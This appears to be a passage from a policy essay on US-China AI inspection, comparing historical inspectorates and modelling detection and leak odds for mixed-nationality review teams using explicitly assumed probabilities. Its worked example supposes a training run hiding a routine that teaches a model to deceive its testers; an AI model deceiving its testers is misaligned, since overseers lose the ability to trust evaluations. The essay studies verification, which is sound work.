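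The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in control of them. Each government would still choose what information to reveal, but these exchanges could help prepare for inspections, because reviewers from two countries can't sign off on the same training run if they disagree about what a test result means.

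The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included promises of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

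American and Chinese officials may have discussed inspection privately, but the public signs are not promising. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Three days before those remarks, his Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. A government that worries about Chinese customers using such chips over the internet would find it difficult to let Chinese officials enter the buildings that house them.

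Even the incident channel requires work that neither side has finished. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. He thinks each would probably need technical staff for this, and that the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. According to AI Frontiers, a serious shock, such as mass unemployment or a terrorist attack using AI, could change both governments' minds quickly.

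## Four staffing plans applied to one review

The two proposals for American and Chinese inspectors rely on nationals of rival states, while other arrangements used neutrals, experts on loan or permanent staff. The table compares nine of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chose the inspectors | Who could object | Expertise the task needed | What leaked | Why it ended or lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
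| Korea, 1953–1956 | Four states, two named by each side | Nobody, once the armistice had named the states | Low | The commission's business, to the side under inspection | The United Nations Command suspended it, blaming obstruction |
| Geneva test-ban plans, 1958–1962 | An Administrator, within fixed shares | The host could comment in advance and have abusers replaced | Moderate, but high for small underground explosions | Nothing, since no post opened | The talks failed |
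| UNSCOM in Iraq, 1991–1998 | UNSCOM, largely from experts lent by governments | Nobody, though Iraq expelled the Americans in 1997 | High | Intercepted Iraqi communications, to the United States | Inspectors left before air strikes and could not return |
| UNMOVIC in Iraq, 2002–2003 | UNMOVIC, which employed them itself | Nobody | High, but with earlier findings to build on | No proven leak by an inspector | The American-led invasion |
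| IAEA in Iran, since 2007 | The IAEA's director general | Iran, without giving a reason | High at enrichment plants | Confidential reports, from an unknown source | Air strikes and war interrupted it |
| British-Norwegian exercises, 2008–2010 | The two governments | Not tested | Low with an information barrier, high for identifying a warhead | No known leak | Grew to include Sweden and the United States |
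| OpenAI's outside assessors, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI, often person by person | High | No known leak by an assessor | Continues as a voluntary pilot |
| MIRI draft treaty | The United States and China | Not specified for declared runs | High | Would send both governments what the inspectorate learns | Not adopted |
| Whole-lab inspection | The United States and China | Not specified | High | Would open trade secrets to rival inspectors | Not adopted |

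Staffing was seldom the only reason an arrangement ended. In Korea, the governments behind the United Nations Command called the Polish and Czechoslovak members' work in the South "an inequitable burden", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea* (1956), but the United States also wanted to bring in new weapons. The cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of nationality, but a simple calculation can do so by keeping the review the same and changing only the team.

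### One review, four teams

Suppose a developer in power A, whose rival is power B, plans a frontier training run with one hidden problem, such as a routine that would teach the model to deceive its testers. The review body can send twelve people. All probabilities in this example are assumed rather than measured.

An expert from A or B who reads the files has a 0.3 chance of spotting the problem, and a neutral reviewer has a 0.1 chance. A reviewer from B has a 0.2 chance of leaking secrets to B, and a neutral reviewer has a 0.02 chance. Reviewers from A never leak to B, but they never report a problem that would stop their own country's run.

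If the reviewers act independently, the team fails only when every member fails. The chance that at least one of them finds and reports the problem is:

detection = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − p<sub>12</sub>)

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the first reviewer's chance, p<sub>2</sub> the second's, and so on. The same formula gives the chance of at least one leak if each p is a reviewer's chance of leaking.

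| Plan | Team | Chance of detection | Chance of a leak to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrals only | 12 neutrals | 1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup> = 72% | 1 − 0.98<sup>12</sup> = 22% |
| Thirds | 4 from A, 4 from B, 4 neutrals | 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup> × 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 84% | 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup> × 0.98<sup>4</sup> = 62% |
| Two powers | 6 from A, 6 from B | 1 − 0.7<sup>6</sup> = 88% | 1 − 0.8<sup>6</sup> = 74% |
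| Split | 8 neutrals read the files, 4 experts from B advise from outside | 1 − 0.82<sup>8</sup> = 80% | 1 − 0.98<sup>8</sup> × 0.97<sup>4</sup> = 25% |

In the split plan, the outside experts' questions raise each neutral reader's chance from 0.1 to 0.18. The experts see only answers cleared of secrets, so each expert has a 0.03 chance of leaking.

Moving from twelve neutrals to the thirds plan raises the chance of detecting a serious problem by about 12 percentage points and the chance of a leak by about 41. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of failure would do. A leak can happen in any review, but a review can miss a serious problem only if the run has one. If one run in ten does, the thirds plan is better only when missing the problem would cost at least 33 times as much as a leak. For a secret worth $250 million, like the earlier example of a method that halves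 the cost of a run, that is about $8 billion. The split plan is better than twelve neutrals once a missed problem would cost four times as much as a leak, or $1 billion. People who expect a dangerous model to cause a catastrophe will therefore accept rival experts much more readily than people who expect an expensive product failure.

AI Frontiers would object that B could steal A's secrets anyway. If B has an even chance of getting the same secret by other means, half the leaks make no difference, and the thirds plan adds about 20 points of risk instead of 41.

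### How much better the neutrals would have to be

Twelve neutrals would match the thirds plan's detection rate if each spotted about one problem in seven (1 − 0.1575<sup>1/12</sup>, or about 0.143) instead of one in ten. Alternatively, the body could send eighteen neutrals with a 0.1 chance each, which would raise detection to 85 percent with a leak risk of 30 percent, about half that of the thirds plan.

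No one has measured these chances for AI reviewers, but other fields offer rough parallels. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a medical journal gave 607 peer reviewers papers with nine major errors deliberately added. The reviewers found 2.6 of the errors on average, or 29 percent, which is close to the 0.3 assumed for experts.

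The gap between experts and others matters more for the break-even. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) asked three groups to look for faults in a bank's telephone service, using a printed 11-line exchange that contained 16 known problems. On average, computer science students found 22 percent of the problems, interface design specialists found 41 percent, and interface design specialists who also knew telephone systems found 60 percent.

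AI researchers who have never worked on a frontier run probably resemble the middle group more than the students. If the same ratio held, their chance would be 0.3 × 41 ÷ 60, or about 0.2, well above the break-even. If they did only as well as the students, their chance would be 0.11, below the break-even. But Nielsen's exchange was short and nobody had tried to hide anything in it, so the gap could be wider in a frontier review.

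A short course may not close the gap. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials in which 616 reviewers received workshops, self-teaching packages, mentoring or feedback from editors. The training had no effect on the quality of their reports, although the estimate was uncertain and results differed between trials. Longer practice might work better. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes cooperate on the technical capacity for verification. The planted faults suggested earlier for testing an AI reviewer could also be used to test human reviewers, and counting how many each group finds would replace the assumed chances of detection with measured ones.

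### Neutral readers with outside advisers

The split plan tries to use B's expertise without showing B the files. Before the review, B's four experts write questions based on faults they have seen in training runs at home. During the review, a neutral reader who notices something odd can send them a description with anything secret removed, such as how far a score rose after a change to the data. The experts reply with more questions or suggest tests, which the readers carry out.

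The split plan's success depends heavily on how much these questions help. If they didn't help at all, eight readers would find the problem only 57 percent of the time, far less often than twelve neutrals would. The questions have to raise each reader's chance of finding the problem to about 0.146 before the split plan does better than twelve neutrals.

Nielsen's results give some reason for optimism. Much of the difference between his two groups of specialists came from five of the 16 problems. One was that the telephone menu gave the number to press before it named the option, so callers had to remember a number before they knew whether they wanted it. Of the specialists who knew telephone systems, 71 percent noticed this, compared with 11 percent of the others. Anyone could check the order of a menu if told to. If expertise in frontier training also consists partly of knowing where to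 look, a list of questions could pass on a good deal of it. The list would help less with a fault that B's experts had never seen.

Someone also has to decide which answers can be sent to the outside experts. A's officials would recognize the secrets, but they could also delete evidence of a fault. Neutral readers would have no motive to hide a fault, but they might let a valuable method through because they did not realize it was new. If poor screening raised each outside expert's chance of leaking from 3 to 10 percent, the plan's leak risk would rise from 25 to 44 percent.

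In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also considers independent checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets. Dong expects governments to keep arguing about where to draw red lines and where test data should come from. Under the split plan, the first argument would probably be over B's list of questions, since A might suspect that some were meant to find out what A knew.

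### Problems that a whole group misses

The formula treats each reviewer's chance of finding the problem as independent of the others', but people with similar training tend to notice the same things, so a second reviewer often repeats what the first one found. If Nielsen's students had been independent, five of them would have found 71 percent of the problems. His groups of five found 51 percent, and it took 14 students to find more than 75 percent. No student noticed that the service used "press" and "enter" for the same action.

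The experts lost much less to this overlap. Groups of two or three specialists in telephone systems found 81 to 90 percent, about three percentage points less than if their findings had been independent. The formula therefore probably overestimates the team of twelve neutrals more than the other teams.

Suppose instead that each neutral expert has a 0.2 chance of detecting any problem in one half of the hidden problems and no chance of detecting those in the other half. Their average chance is still 0.1, but twelve of them would now detect only 47 percent of the problems, and adding more neutrals could never raise this above 50 percent. The thirds plan would fall by only one percentage point, to 83 percent, because B's experts could still detect both kinds of problem.

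Experts can have blind spots too, especially if they learned from the same papers or worked in the same few laboratories. If the experts were the ones who could see only half of the problems, with a 0.6 chance of catching each of those, the two-power plan would drop from 88 to 50 percent, and the thirds plan would drop to 66 percent. A team with varied backgrounds is safer when nobody knows which group has the blind spot. The British participants in the warhead exercises valued their Norwegian colleagues for a similar reason.

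### One intelligence service behind several reviewers

The thirds plan's leak risk of 62 percent is calculated as if each of B's four nationals decides alone whether to talk, but their government might decide for all of them. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), about a quarter of the Soviet citizens in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers, and all the Soviet citizens there had to respond to requests for help from the KGB, the Soviet security service. The Cipher Brief reports that Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet UN official who worked for the CIA before he defected, said half were intelligence officers or had intelligence tasks.

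The Senate report says that Soviet employees handed their entire UN salaries to their country's mission, which paid them roughly what its own diplomats earned. If so, UN contracts like those UNMOVIC later used would not have made them independent. American intelligence agencies prepared the report and had an interest in making the threat look large. The rival it describes no longer exists, and an intelligence officer at the UN did not necessarily learn any secrets. But the report's count of 69 Soviet citizens at the IAEA shows that an inspectorate can employ many of a rival's nationals.

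Central direction could raise or lower the leak risk. If B's service told all four reviewers to report on one review out of five, and they otherwise kept quiet, the leak risk under the thirds plan would fall to 26 percent. Each leak would be worse, since B could combine four people's recollections. If the service demanded a report on every review and the reviewers obeyed, a leak would be certain under both the thirds and the two-power plans. Under the split plan, B would receive every cleared answer, so the safety of A's secrets would depend entirely on how well the answers were cleared.

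Such reports need not involve spying. Time's *The Mess in Korea* observed that the Polish and Czechoslovak members were learning a lot for their side just by looking around southern docks and airfields, as the armistice allowed.

B's service could also interfere with the findings. It might tell its nationals to keep quiet about a security weakness so that its hackers could use it later. Detection would then fall to 34 percent under the thirds plan and to zero under the two-power plan. It might also tell them to invent a problem to delay A's run, which the calculation leaves out.

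Neutral reviewers could also be recruited as agents. According to The Press' *Truce Team in Korea* (1956), a Polish defector named Bialer claimed that the Polish members in Korea had special funds for recruiting agents in the other delegations. His claim is hearsay, which he attributed to senior sources. If similar efforts raised each neutral's chance of leaking from 0.02 to 0.05, the risk of a leak from a team of twelve would rise from 22 to 46 percent. The risk would match that of the thirds plan if each neutral's chance were about 0.078, nearly four times the original assumption.

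### Whether A's experts would report a problem

The harshest assumption in the example is that A's nationals never report against A. Under it, four of the twelve people in the thirds plan contribute nothing, and replacing them with neutrals would raise detection from 84 to 90 percent.

Governments have had reasons to include host nationals anyway. In April 1959 Wadsworth, in *Telegram Supnu 382 From Geneva*, urged Washington to accept "a strictly limited number of host country nationals" at the test-ban control posts. He suggested arguing that the host also had an interest in posts that worked properly. A host could have the same interest in an AI review, because a dangerous model would probably harm the country that trained it before it harmed others.

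If A's experts reported everything they found, the thirds plan would detect 96 percent of hidden problems (1 − 0.7<sup>8</sup> × 0.9<sup>4</sup>), with no increase in leaks. If they reported only half, it would still detect 92 percent. No other change to the example helps as much with so little risk to A's secrets.

Taken to its limit, this would favor a team made up entirely of A's nationals, which, according to Time, is what Soviet negotiators wanted in the later test-ban talks. Under the original assumptions, such a team would detect nothing. If its members were honest, it would detect 99 percent and leak nothing to B. But B could not tell an honest team that had found no fault from a dishonest team that had hidden one, so B would have no reason to accept the result.

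A mixed team could still benefit if A's experts could speak without risking their careers. Scher and colleagues already rely on whistleblowers to expose banned work. A treaty could encourage reviewers to speak up too by letting them report privately and protecting them from prosecution or dismissal at home.

The review body would also need a rule about how many reviewers must agree. Hansard records that in Korea, two of the four members could block a joint report. The calculation assumes that one reviewer's finding is enough. If at least two had to find the problem independently, the chance of detecting it would fall from 72 to 34 percent for twelve neutrals, from 84 to 50 percent for the thirds plan, and from 80 to 44 percent for the split plan. The review body could avoid most of that loss by letting any reviewer file a finding alone and requiring the others to answer it in writing.
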